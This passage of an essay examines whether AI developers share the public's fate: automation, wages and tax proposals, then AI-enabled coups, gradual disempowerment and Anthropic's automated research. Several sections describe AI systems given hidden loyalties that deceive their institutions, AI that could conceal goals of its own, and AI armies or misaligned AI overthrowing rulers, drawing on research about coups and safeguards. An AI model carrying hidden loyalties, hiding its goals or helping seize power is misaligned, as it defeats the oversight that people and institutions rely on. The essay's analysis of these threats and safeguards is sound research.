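An AI company without rivals can charge an employer almost as much as the worker it replaces did. If rivals undercut it, most of the savings from replacing the worker go to the employer. If the employer also has rivals, it has to cut its prices, and most of the savings go to customers. In every case, the worker loses their wage, minus whatever they can earn elsewhere.

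That last amount matters a lot. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found in 1993 that long-serving American workers who lost their jobs at struggling firms still earned about a quarter less years later. If many people lose their jobs at once, they also compete for the remaining jobs and push down pay for workers whom AI hasn't replaced.

AI will not cause mass unemployment if it mostly takes over the simpler parts of people's jobs and makes them more productive. In a speech called *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gives the example of spreadsheets, which did this for accountants.

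If AI does replace people, competition reduces developers' gains but doesn't make them poor. American employers spend roughly $15 trillion a year on pay and benefits. If AI took over a tenth of that work and AI companies kept $10 of every $100 previously spent on it, they would make $150 billion a year. A founder who owned 2 per cent of a company earning a third of this would be entitled to $1 billion a year. That founder's exposure ratio would be negative, so by the earlier formula no risk of mass unemployment would be high enough to deter them.

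Some investors gain even if competition eliminates the AI companies' profits. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, keeps more than 70 cents of each dollar of sales after direct production costs, and rivalry between AI companies increases demand for its chips. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell chips or computing power to AI developers and also own shares in them.

Barr describes two scenarios without forecasting either. AI could become a cheap commodity with widely shared gains, or a few companies could dominate and most of the returns could go to their owners. He sees some reasons to expect the second, because the companies with the most data and computing power build the best models, and those models help to build the next ones. But competition had kept access to AI relatively broad when he spoke at Yale in November, according to the Indian news agency IANS (2026).

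### What the labour share shows

The *labour share* is the part of national income paid to workers, and most of the rest goes to owners of capital. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

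Most of the decline in workers' share of income came more than a decade before ChatGPT, too early to blame on AI. A separate official measure, which also counts part of what self-employed people earn, was 63.9 per cent in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). It has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*), and was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

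A lower labour share doesn't mean lower pay either, because the share falls whenever output per hour grows faster than hourly pay. If output per hour rises by 2.1 per cent, as it did in the year to the third quarter, and pay rises by 1 per cent after inflation, a labour share of 53.7 per cent drops to 53.1 per cent, while everybody who still has a job is better off. Reuters' *US workers’ share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) describes output gains outpacing wage growth.

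AI probably explains little of the productivity growth so far. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) that the gains predate AI. Only about a quarter of businesses used AI in December 2026, according to Census Bureau surveys, which count a business as a user even if AI has changed very little about how the business operates.

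The boom in data centre construction also makes the figures harder to interpret. When a company buys chips for a new data centre, the chip maker's profit counts as income from capital, even if the data centre has not yet replaced any workers. AI could therefore lower the labour share for a while without putting anyone out of work.

### Has AI already cost people their jobs?

Employers say AI has already led to job cuts. From January to October 2026, they announced 617,189 job cuts in the United States and attributed 121,401 of them to AI, up from 54,836 attributed to AI in all of 2025, according to the Taiwanese news site Yam News (2026). But they attributed only 1,265 to AI in October, the lowest monthly figure of the year. These figures rely on employers' own explanations, and a company may rather tell investors that it is adopting AI than that its sales are weak. The number attributed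 to AI is also small in a country where employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month.

Payroll records are better evidence. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of American firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over. They found no sign of job losses across the economy. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4 per cent in the most susceptible fifth of occupations.

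Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Between 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most susceptible fifths of jobs and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. This left their employment in the susceptible jobs 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with a shortfall of 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

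Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than firing them. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, and held steady or rose where they mainly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not say that AI caused all this. The two groups of occupations had already moved apart around the time of the pandemic, though they were roughly back to their old positions by November 2022. The gap shrinks after adjusting for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes the two most popular alternative explanations less convincing.

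*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds a similar pattern in public data. It compares how young people fared in susceptible jobs and in other jobs, then subtracts the same difference for older workers. In the national household survey, the resulting gap is about an eighth. But the number of young people in susceptible jobs had barely changed, so it is more accurate to say that they fell behind than that they lost their jobs.

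Studies of the whole workforce tend to find less harm to workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations susceptible to AI, linked their answers to official records, and found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or hours through 2024. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis found that employment grew more in the American sectors most exposed to AI, also through 2024. These results are compatible with losses limited to people starting their careers. They also come from a time when AI systems could answer questions but rarely finish a day's work unaided, so they are a poor guide to the next few years.

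So far, AI has probably made it harder for some young people to find a first job, but it has not caused mass unemployment. Barr reached much the same view in November, when he told his audience at Yale to prepare for "serious short-term disruptions" even though AI had displaced relatively few workers (Reuters' *Fed's Barr*, 2026).

### Would developers run out of customers?

Workers are also customers, so owners who replaced them all might ruin themselves. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry in which this danger is real and every firm foresees it, but the firms still automate too much.

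With their illustrative figures, AI does the $100 of work in the example for $30, so the employer saves $70. The displaced worker replaces 30 per cent of the lost income through a new job or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. But if the industry consists of seven firms, the one that automated bears only $5 of that loss and its rivals bear the rest.

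The firm gains $65, while the industry as a whole gains only $35. Each further task is harder to automate, and firms keep going until the extra difficulty of the next one costs them $65. Their combined profits would be highest if they all stopped when it cost $35. Instead, they automate nearly twice as many tasks and get just over a quarter of the extra profit they could have had. With a very large number of firms, they would get none of it.

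The trap would be worse if displaced workers found no other income and had spent all their wages on the industry's products. Each automated task would then cost the industry $100 in sales to save $70. Every firm would still automate, because it would expect a private gain of about $56.

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of their roles unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. An executive who expects other companies to cut staff too has little reason to keep workers to support consumer demand, since it will fall anyway.

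In this model, the owners who suffer are those who buy AI, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't include the profits of the company that sells it. That company receives $30 for every automated task, so the excess automation would increase its sales by 86 per cent. Its sales would fall only later, if its customers became so poor that they bought less AI.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, appeal to this longer-term interest. They want writers, researchers and other people whose work goes into AI to bargain collectively with the companies that use that work, and they tell large technology companies that such bargaining would help them avoid impoverishing their own customers. But an AI company that paid more would bear the whole cost, while its rivals would also benefit from customers having more money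 to spend.

A large fall in wages need not cause a collapse in demand, because someone else receives the money. Suppose $100 moves from workers, who would have spent $95 of it, to owners, who spend $50. Spending falls by $45 unless something replaces it. Companies could invest the unspent money, governments could tax or borrow it and spend it, or central banks could cut interest rates until somebody wanted to use it. Demand can come from purchases of yachts, data centres and weapons as well as groceries, but people who have only their labour to sell would fare badly in such an economy.

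The United States may already be partway towards this. Moody's Analytics estimated in 2025 that the richest tenth of American households accounted for nearly half of consumer spending, although economists dispute the figure. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November. Investment in AI contributed to that growth, and there was no sign of a shortage of demand.

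A sudden wave of job losses would be more dangerous to developers than a slow one. People would stop paying their mortgages, banks would lend less, and share prices would fall before governments could respond. AI companies that had borrowed heavily to build data centres could fail. Developers also hold much of their wealth in shares, and the Nasdaq index lost 78 per cent of its value between 2000 and 2002. A founder worth $10 billion would still have $2.2 billion after a loss that large, but an employee whose shares became worthless might lose their job as well.

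### Would the public make them pay?

Public anger could be a bigger threat to developers than a shortage of customers. Reuters reported that a backlash against the rapid building of AI helped decide the midterm elections of November 2026. In an AP-NORC poll published that October, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly.

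These opinions have not yet reduced developers' profits much. Public opinion affects profits only when it changes laws or what people buy, and more than a billion people were using AI by then. None of the several major proposals in Congress to regulate the most capable AI had become law by early December. The proposals are mainly about dangerous models, but some would also restrain automation. For example, the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI's abilities grow.

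*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists the tax proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders wants large AI companies to pay a one-time tax in shares, which would start a public investment fund. Senator Mark Kelly's plan would have technology companies contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that accounts for data centres' energy use. Virginia has gone furthest by approving a tax tied to data centres' electricity use, but that tax addresses the strain on the power grid and does not help laid-off workers.

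AI companies' political spending gives some idea of how worried they are. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI regulation. That is a lot for an election campaign, but it was about 0.02 per cent of OpenAI's value at the time. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group, so not all AI companies see regulation as a threat.

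Trade with China is a precedent for companies profiting while many workers lose their jobs. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and their colleagues estimated that Chinese imports eliminated between 2 million and 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011. The political reaction was fierce, but the United States didn't impose broad tariffs on Chinese goods until 2018, and the tariffs didn't take back what importers and their shareholders had already earned. AI developers could likewise sell their shares years before a political backlash affected them.

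AI might provoke a faster reaction because it threatens the jobs of lawyers, programmers and journalists, who are good at getting politicians' attention. These workers would have to use that influence while employers and governments still needed their work.

### What would a tax on AI do?

Taxing developers' profits would share out the gains, but it wouldn't give developers a reason to prevent mass unemployment. A company that pays half its profit in tax still prefers a $70 profit to a $10 profit. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a profits tax therefore leaves the amount of automation unchanged. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, also leaves it unchanged, because firms receive the extra spending whether or not they automate.

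They recommend instead a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that other firms lose when the task is automated. With seven firms, that would be $30 on each $100 of work. Automation would fall by 46 per cent, and the AI company's sales would fall with it, so a developer would have most reason to fear this tax. The government could spend the money on retraining, and if displaced workers found better jobs, it could lower the tax. To charge the tax, it would have to find out which tasks each firm had automated, which is easy enough when a call centre closes but much harder when a law firm hires two trainees instead of five.

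Faivre and Cen are also concerned about government revenue. American payroll taxes pay for pensions and health care, and an employer who replaces a worker with AI stops paying them. These taxes come to $15.30 on $100 of ordinary wages. If the employer and the AI company keep $80 in profit between them, corporation tax at 21 per cent raises $16.80, which covers the loss. If competition forces them to pass $60 of that on to customers, only $20 of profit is left to tax, and the government gets $4.20. Competition therefore does the most to limit developers' wealth but leaves the least public money for displaced workers, unless the government also taxes spending or the use of AI.

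Faivre and Cen warn that companies may respond to these taxes by moving to countries with lower taxes, passing the cost on to customers, or lobbying for exemptions. They also warn that the revenue won't reach displaced workers unless the law reserves it for them. Defining AI for tax purposes is also hard. One advantage of taxes is that the US Senate can pass them by a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 of its 100 votes.

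### What AI executives have said

Some developers have been unusually frank about job losses. In May 2025 Dario Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. Unemployment was still relatively low in September 2026, as Crosby notes, though Amodei's five years don't end until May 2030. His warning is also good advertising for AI, though that doesn't make it insincere.

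Amodei suggested that AI companies might pay about 3 per cent of their revenue to the government to redistribute, and admitted that this was against his economic interest. That would raise 90 cents on the $30 AI bill. The rate would have to be 51 per cent just to replace the lost payroll taxes.

In 2021 Sam Altman proposed a larger scheme, the American Equity Fund. Big companies would pay 2.5 per cent of their market value into it each year, mostly in shares, and a similar tax on private land would add to it. Every adult citizen would receive part of the fund. Faivre and Cen report that OpenAI revived the idea in a recent policy paper. Unlike the windfall clause that Tan proposed to slow a race, the fund would not depend on a rival's promise.

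Paying 2.5 per cent a year in new shares would reduce a founder's stake to about 60 per cent of its original size after twenty years. But if the company's value grew by more than 2.6 per cent a year, the founder would still get richer. In a 2025 essay, Altman expected "whole classes of jobs going away", but also argued that the world would be getting rich so quickly that it could consider policies it had never been able to afford.

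## Could developers end up on the winning side of a seizure of power?

Mass unemployment might make developers richer, but only as a side effect of selling a useful product. In a seizure of power, the winner gains the very power that others lose, such as voters' say over the government. A developer who expected to be the winner would have a negative exposure ratio, and heavier losses for everyone else could mean a bigger gain for them. The self-interest that the shared-fate argument expects to make developers avoid a catastrophe would then give this developer a reason to cause one.

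Few developers could reasonably expect to win, though, and those who lost might suffer more than an ordinary citizen.

### Why coups have needed so many people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group in Oxford. Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any in mature democracies. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to collect taxes and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse.

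A coup can succeed with the support of a tenth of the army if the rest stands by. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. The plotters' main task is therefore to convince the army that they have already won. They capture the radio station, announce that the generals support them, and count on nobody daring to contradict them. Some plotters call a meeting of senior officers, announce that everyone there has agreed to the coup, and watch whether anyone objects.

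The new rulers then have to govern. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back.

AI could remove the need for cooperation at both stages. Robots and drones could replace reluctant soldiers, and AI systems could do the work of officials who resigned or workers who went on strike. In another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson stresses that cooperation stops being necessary when AI replaces people completely. An officer whose work AI only speeds up can still refuse orders. The danger he describes therefore depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and on machines that can do a soldier's physical work.

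### Three ways AI could help a plotter

One danger is AI that openly obeys a single leader. A president could argue that military robots should follow the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do, and use a crisis to rush them into service before anyone had settled how they should respond to an illegal order. The US Constitution has no provision on robot armies, and Davidson isn't confident that it would forbid an army that answered only to the president. A chief executive could replace engineers with AI that followed any lawful instruction, even one that most engineers would find appalling.

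AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while really serving one person. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies pose the greatest risk here. If AI did most of a company's research, few people would be able to notice, and the loyalty could spread as each generation of AI helped to build the next. Davidson told 80,000 Hours in April 2025 that AI systems were not yet clever enough for this and that testers would probably catch an attempt, but he expected both to change.

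Finally, a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself. In Davidson's example, a leader diverts 1 per cent of a company's computing power and gets the equivalent of a million very able people working out how to take over. AI companies already use models internally for months before releasing them. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. Companies have good reasons not to release a model that is expert at hacking, but keeping it secret also leaves the people who might stop a takeover with weaker tools.

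These dangers reinforce one another. A chief executive with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to create hidden loyalties that nobody outside the company could detect.

### Who might try, and how likely is it?

Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson doesn't think anyone at a leading AI company is planning one today. He worries more about people who want a little more influence at each step and eventually find that they could take complete control.

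Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, a figure he calls "very made up". He thought some of the necessary steps were likely but gave perhaps two of them only a 40 per cent chance each, which makes 16 per cent for both. He was unsure whether a leader would do something as flagrant as creating a hidden loyalty, and whether the plan would work. He also wondered whether his estimate should be higher, since either a company or the government might try. The Cognitive Revolution gives the period as thirty years and the chance without AI as perhaps 2 per cent, so AI would account for about four-fifths of the danger.

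The figure is most useful as a comparison. Davidson gives a takeover by misaligned AI roughly the same 10 per cent.

### Would the company or the state win?

An AI company starts with one great advantage because it already has the AI, whereas a head of state would have to intervene in the company's work to get exclusive access. But the state has soldiers, police, courts and the legal authority to use them.

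The company would also have to keep its plot secret for much longer. Davidson points out that somebody might invent a new test five years later, run it on an old model and find the hidden loyalty. A president could pursue loyal AI openly, claim a lawful reason for each step, and remove opponents along the way. If Congress or the courts blocked one step, the president might lose very little.

Controlling an army through hidden loyalties would be technically difficult too. Davidson expects armies to use hundreds of specialised AI systems, and a company would have to control enough of them without the army's security staff noticing. He knows of no weapons manufacturer that has staged a coup. Soldiers operate the weapons, and several firms make them, so the manufacturers would have to conspire with one another and with the troops. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for troops, but a single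 company could act alone only if the army depended on it for nearly everything.

Forethought also describes a company that builds its own army. The company automates all its work, raises trillions of dollars and fills its factories with robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to build tiny drones, which attack military and government leaders. This can work only if the government waits until the company is strong enough to resist.

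Governments often act against rich people much sooner than that. Russia arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then its richest man, in 2003, imprisoned him for ten years and took over most of his oil company. In 2020 Chinese regulators halted a share sale worth more than $30 billion by the financial company Ant Group, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them. Neither man posed a military threat. An American president has less freedom to do this, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that Washington can also pressure a company that displeases it.

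The state therefore looks more likely to win, at least until a company has armed forces of its own. A developer that supplied the ruler might still not share in the victory, because the ruler would need its AI but not necessarily the developer itself, and could take over the company once the army's robots were obedient.

### Could a company win without a coup?

A company might gain enormous power without overthrowing anyone. Hadshar described one possibility to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025. In it, elections continue, but political parties use AI companies' biased systems to help choose their candidates. The candidates compete to offer the most generous state payments to people who no longer have jobs, while a few owners decide foreign policy and shape what the public believes. Many voters are getting richer, so they don't object.

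To get that far, a company would need a lead that rivals couldn't close. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) explains how a lead could grow even if the rivals did nothing wrong. Suppose two economies follow the same path, with one of them a single step ahead, and growth keeps accelerating. If the size of each economy is e raised to the power t², where t is the number of steps it has taken, the comparison looks like this:

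| Steps taken by the follower | Steps taken by the leader | Size of the leader's economy relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 2 | 20 times |
| 2 | 3 | 148 times |

If both economies grew at a constant rate, the leader would stay 2.7 times as large. If growth accelerates, the follower reaches each stage only after the leader has moved on to a faster one. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a leader could make a temporary advantage permanent by buying up scarce minerals and sites for power stations, filing patents on a huge scale, or influencing regulation.

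The example assumes that growth will accelerate and that the follower can't copy the leader. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that followers copy AI quickly and cheaply. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Forethought thinks the most advanced AI has many features of one, since a model is very expensive to develop but serving another customer costs little. Goldstein and Salib reply that even a $1 billion training bill is modest for a company like OpenAI, which expected over $13 billion in revenue in 2025.

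Goldstein and Salib also point out that doubling a model's performance takes a vast increase in computing power, so a model almost as good as the best can be much cheaper. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model, V3, for just over $5 million, not counting the research that made it possible. Goldstein and Salib estimate that such followers are about six months behind the leaders. They doubt that the most popular company will get far ahead by collecting more data from its users, because AI now improves mainly by practising on hard problems.

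In one of their scenarios, four AI companies each have annual revenue of $10 trillion in 2045, together equal to about 6 per cent of the world economy. Fierce competition reduces their profit margins to 1 per cent, so each makes $100 billion a year in profit. Their owners would gain far less than monopolists would, but Goldstein and Salib still describe the companies as "immensely powerful". A thin profit margin wouldn't stop a chief executive from deciding how the company's AI behaves in a large part of the economy.

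Competition also protects people better from high prices than from coups. A government under attack can't wait six months for a cheaper model, as a customer can. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of matching a given model halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a $1 billion model would still cost about $600 million six months later. And if a company keeps an ability secret, customers can't turn to a rival's version of it.

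If Goldstein and Salib are right, though, any company that tries to take over will always have several rivals close behind it, and they will have strong reasons to expose it. Its leaders would then be more likely to lose, which strengthens the shared-fate argument. Competition between companies is less of an obstacle to a head of state, who might be able to get AI from all of them.

### What odds would make it worth trying?

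Suppose winning would leave a leader better off than they are now by W, and losing would leave them worse off by C. If their chance of ending up on the winning side is q, the expected value of trying is qW − (1 − q)C, which is positive only when W/C is greater than (1 − q)/q. With a one-in-five chance, the gain from winning has to be more than four times the loss from failing.

Trying to seize power is a big risk, because losing could mean prison or death. Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose mercenaries marched towards Moscow in June 2023, called off his mutiny within a day and died in a plane crash two months later. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out to Davidson that the head of an AI company has an unusually pleasant life to lose. A person with $10 billion can already buy almost anything, so more money could hardly make up for the risk. The risk might be worth taking for someone who wanted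 above all to decide humanity's future.

One chance in five may also be too high. If the president and the heads of four AI companies all tried to seize power, and one of them was certain to succeed, their average chance would be one in five. The company heads' chances would be lower if the state had the advantage, and everyone's would be lower if democracy might survive.

Colleagues are another obstacle. Hundreds of people help develop a leading model, Davidson told 80,000 Hours, and some of them might notice a plot and report it. A leader could reduce that risk by having AI do these people's work, but would then depend on the AI's loyalty.

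Filan suggested that a plotter should worry, because an AI that can conceal its loyalty to the chief executive may also be able to conceal goals of its own. Davidson replied that a company that had already released its AI would have accepted much of this risk. But he agreed that a plotter would probably want to spread the AI faster, especially through the army, and that fear of misalignment could hold the plotter back. Even after a successful coup, the AI could overthrow the new ruler, who would then share everyone else's fate.

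### Allies and staff

A successful coup could still be disastrous for the people who helped. Forethought warns that a ruler with loyal AI could replace even the closest allies. Rulers have turned on their supporters even without AI. Nikita Khrushchev told the Soviet Communist Party in 1956 that Stalin's regime had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidate members of the Central Committee chosen in 1934, or 70 per cent of a group who were among the most senior people on the winning side. Stalin had to replace them because he still needed officials to run the country, but a ruler with AI officials might not need human replacements.

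The next table shows how quickly the odds worsen for people further from the leader. The percentages are made up for illustration.

| Position | Chance that the coup succeeds | Chance of sharing in the victory if it does | Overall chance of winning | What winning must be worth, relative to the cost of losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 20% | 100% | 20% | 4 times |
| Close ally | 20% | 50% | 10% | 9 times |
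| Senior manager | 20% | 10% | 2% | 49 times |
| Ordinary employee | 20% | 1% | 0.2% | 499 times |

Allies who foresaw this would want a guarantee, but nobody could enforce a promise against a ruler who controlled the courts and the army. This should make allies harder to recruit, which matters much less if the leader can do without human allies.

Most staff would be on the losing side even if their own company won. AI would have replaced many of them before the coup, since their absence makes a secret plot possible. The new ruler would decide what their shares were worth. An employee who knew how the AI had become loyal to one person would also be a threat to that person, so some staff could have an exposure ratio above 1. Hadshar told Qureshi that the losers would include people at AI companies that weren't in the lead, along with some of today's elite.

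Shared fate therefore gives staff a strong reason to resist, but Hadshar lists several ways resistance could fail. Events could move too fast for courts and legislatures, and people might mistake a permanent shift in power for ordinary corruption. A war or mass unemployment could distract them. Investors and other influential people might keep quiet because AI was making them rich.

### Why someone might try anyway

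Leaders act on the odds they believe in, which may be far from the true ones. Suppose a leader values winning at 2 and losing at −1. If the true chance of winning is one in five, trying has an expected value of −0.4, but a leader who believes the chance is even will calculate it as 0.5. People who have built successful AI companies have already succeeded at least once when the odds were against them, which could easily make them overconfident.

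Fear of a worse winner can also make an attempt to seize power seem reasonable. Suppose a leader thinks that if they do nothing, there is an even chance that someone else will seize power, and that this would be as bad for them as a failed attempt of their own. The expected loss from doing nothing is then half the loss from a failed attempt. If their own attempt has a one-in-five chance of success, trying is better if winning is worth more than 1.5 times what they would lose by failing, compared with four times without that threat. If they are certain that someone else will take over, any chance of winning is better than none. Tan found the same reasoning in the race to deploy AGI, where the shared loss cancels out.

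A leader who reasons like this may feel honourable. In another of Forethought's scenarios, the head of a government AI project secretly makes its systems loyal to himself because he fears what the Pentagon would do with them. Later, when the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, the project head has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

Most AI executives may judge their chances correctly and want nothing to do with a coup, but it takes only one to attempt it, so the danger comes from whoever is most confident of success or most afraid of the others.

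### Safeguards, and who would agree to them

Forethought proposes safeguards that would make an attempt less likely to succeed. AI companies would train their systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. Independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties, and the companies' security would have to protect against their own chief executives as well as outsiders. Governments would buy military AI from several companies and make sure no single person could command enough of it to seize power. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a robot while another's could shut the robot down.

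Forethought also wants companies to tell outsiders what their internal models can do, and to give legislators, auditors and others access to powerful AI. It advises governments against merging all advanced AI development into one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. A single project might be easier to protect from foreign spies and would end the race between companies, but a plotter would need to subvert only one organisation.

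AI that always obeyed the law could also be dangerous. Filan pointed out that the United States began with an illegal rebellion, and that a law-abiding AI army might prevent a justified rebellion in future. Davidson accepted this was a real difficulty. A ruler might also change the law first, as elected leaders in Venezuela and Hungary did while removing limits on their power.

A powerful leader could try to remove the safeguards too. Forethought replies that some of them, such as the terms of a contract between a company and the government, can't be changed without the other side's consent. It also expects many potential plotters to be opportunists, who would seize power if it were easy but wouldn't spend years dismantling obstacles.

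Forethought's greatest hope is that even powerful leaders will support these rules while nobody knows who would win. This is a version of the shared-fate argument, and it works best when several contenders have similar chances. Suppose a leader has a one in five chance of winning and thinks winning would be twice as good as losing would be bad. That leader is better off if nobody can seize power. But if the leader's company pulls ahead and the chance rises to one in two, the leader does better without the rules. Staff also have the most influence early on, because refusing to help remove a safeguard is effective only while the company still needs them.

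## If humans lose influence gradually, when do developers lose theirs?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose most of their influence even if AI improves in small steps and no person or AI system tries to seize power. Companies, governments and individuals would hand work and decisions to AI because it was cheaper or better. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent and might end in human extinction.

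### Why institutions serve people

Voters and consumers steer institutions on purpose, for example through elections and boycotts. Kulveit and colleagues think people get more of their influence from the fact that economies, cultures and states can't run without them.

Businesses need workers, and workers spend their wages, so businesses profit by making what people want. If AI does the work, people have no money to spend unless they own capital or someone else supports them.

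Culture depends on people too. A belief system that ruined all its followers would tend to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it no matter how much harm it did.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue rely less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. The same might be true of a government that lived on taxes from AI companies. It would also have less to fear from protests if AI did the policing.

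Losing influence in one area speeds up losses in others. A company that saves money by replacing workers can spend more on lobbying against rules that would protect workers. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI and paid everyone an income, people would get their living from a state that no longer depended on them.

People could have less and less say even while they live well and get richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

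### Who would lose influence first?

Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about humanity as a whole, but developers' self-interest is useful as a warning only if they lose influence early enough to do something about it. One way to work out the order in which groups lose influence is to ask what would happen if each refused to cooperate. A group has leverage as long as its refusal would cause problems for other people.

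The order below is an inference from how easily AI could replace each group.

| Group | Leverage it would lose | What would show the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceable workers | Strikes and resignations | A strike no longer interrupts production |
| Voters and small states | Taxes, military service and consent; for small states, access to their markets | Governments live on AI companies' taxes and ignore large majorities; small states can't enforce their own AI laws |
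| Creative and professional workers | The public's attention and trust in their judgement | AI makes most of what people read and watch, and professionals approve work they can't check |
| AI company staff | Refusal to build a system | Research continues at the same pace after many researchers leave |
| Executives | The final say | Executives who overrule AI advice do worse, and boards replace them |
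| Owners | Control of their property | Dividends still arrive, but shareholders' votes change nothing |

Voters would lose influence early in this order, even though elections might continue for decades. They could still vote, but governments would have much less to fear from ignoring their votes. A small state whose hospitals and banks ran on foreign AI could hardly threaten to ban it.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring some of these changes, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much popular content people still create. Pay would be a misleading guide, because a group could be better paid than ever shortly before it lost its leverage. In a simplified model they describe, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

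### How much of its own work has Anthropic automated?

AI company staff might lose their leverage much earlier than the table suggests. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic published the essay while preparing to sell shares to the public, so the company had a reason to make its AI look impressive.

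By the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, calculated that the increase still implied that researchers' output had more than doubled, though some of his colleagues disagree (Kwa, 2026).

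Claude is weaker at deciding what to try next. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly and asked its models to suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 per cent for the best model the previous November. But when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

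Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models.

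Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

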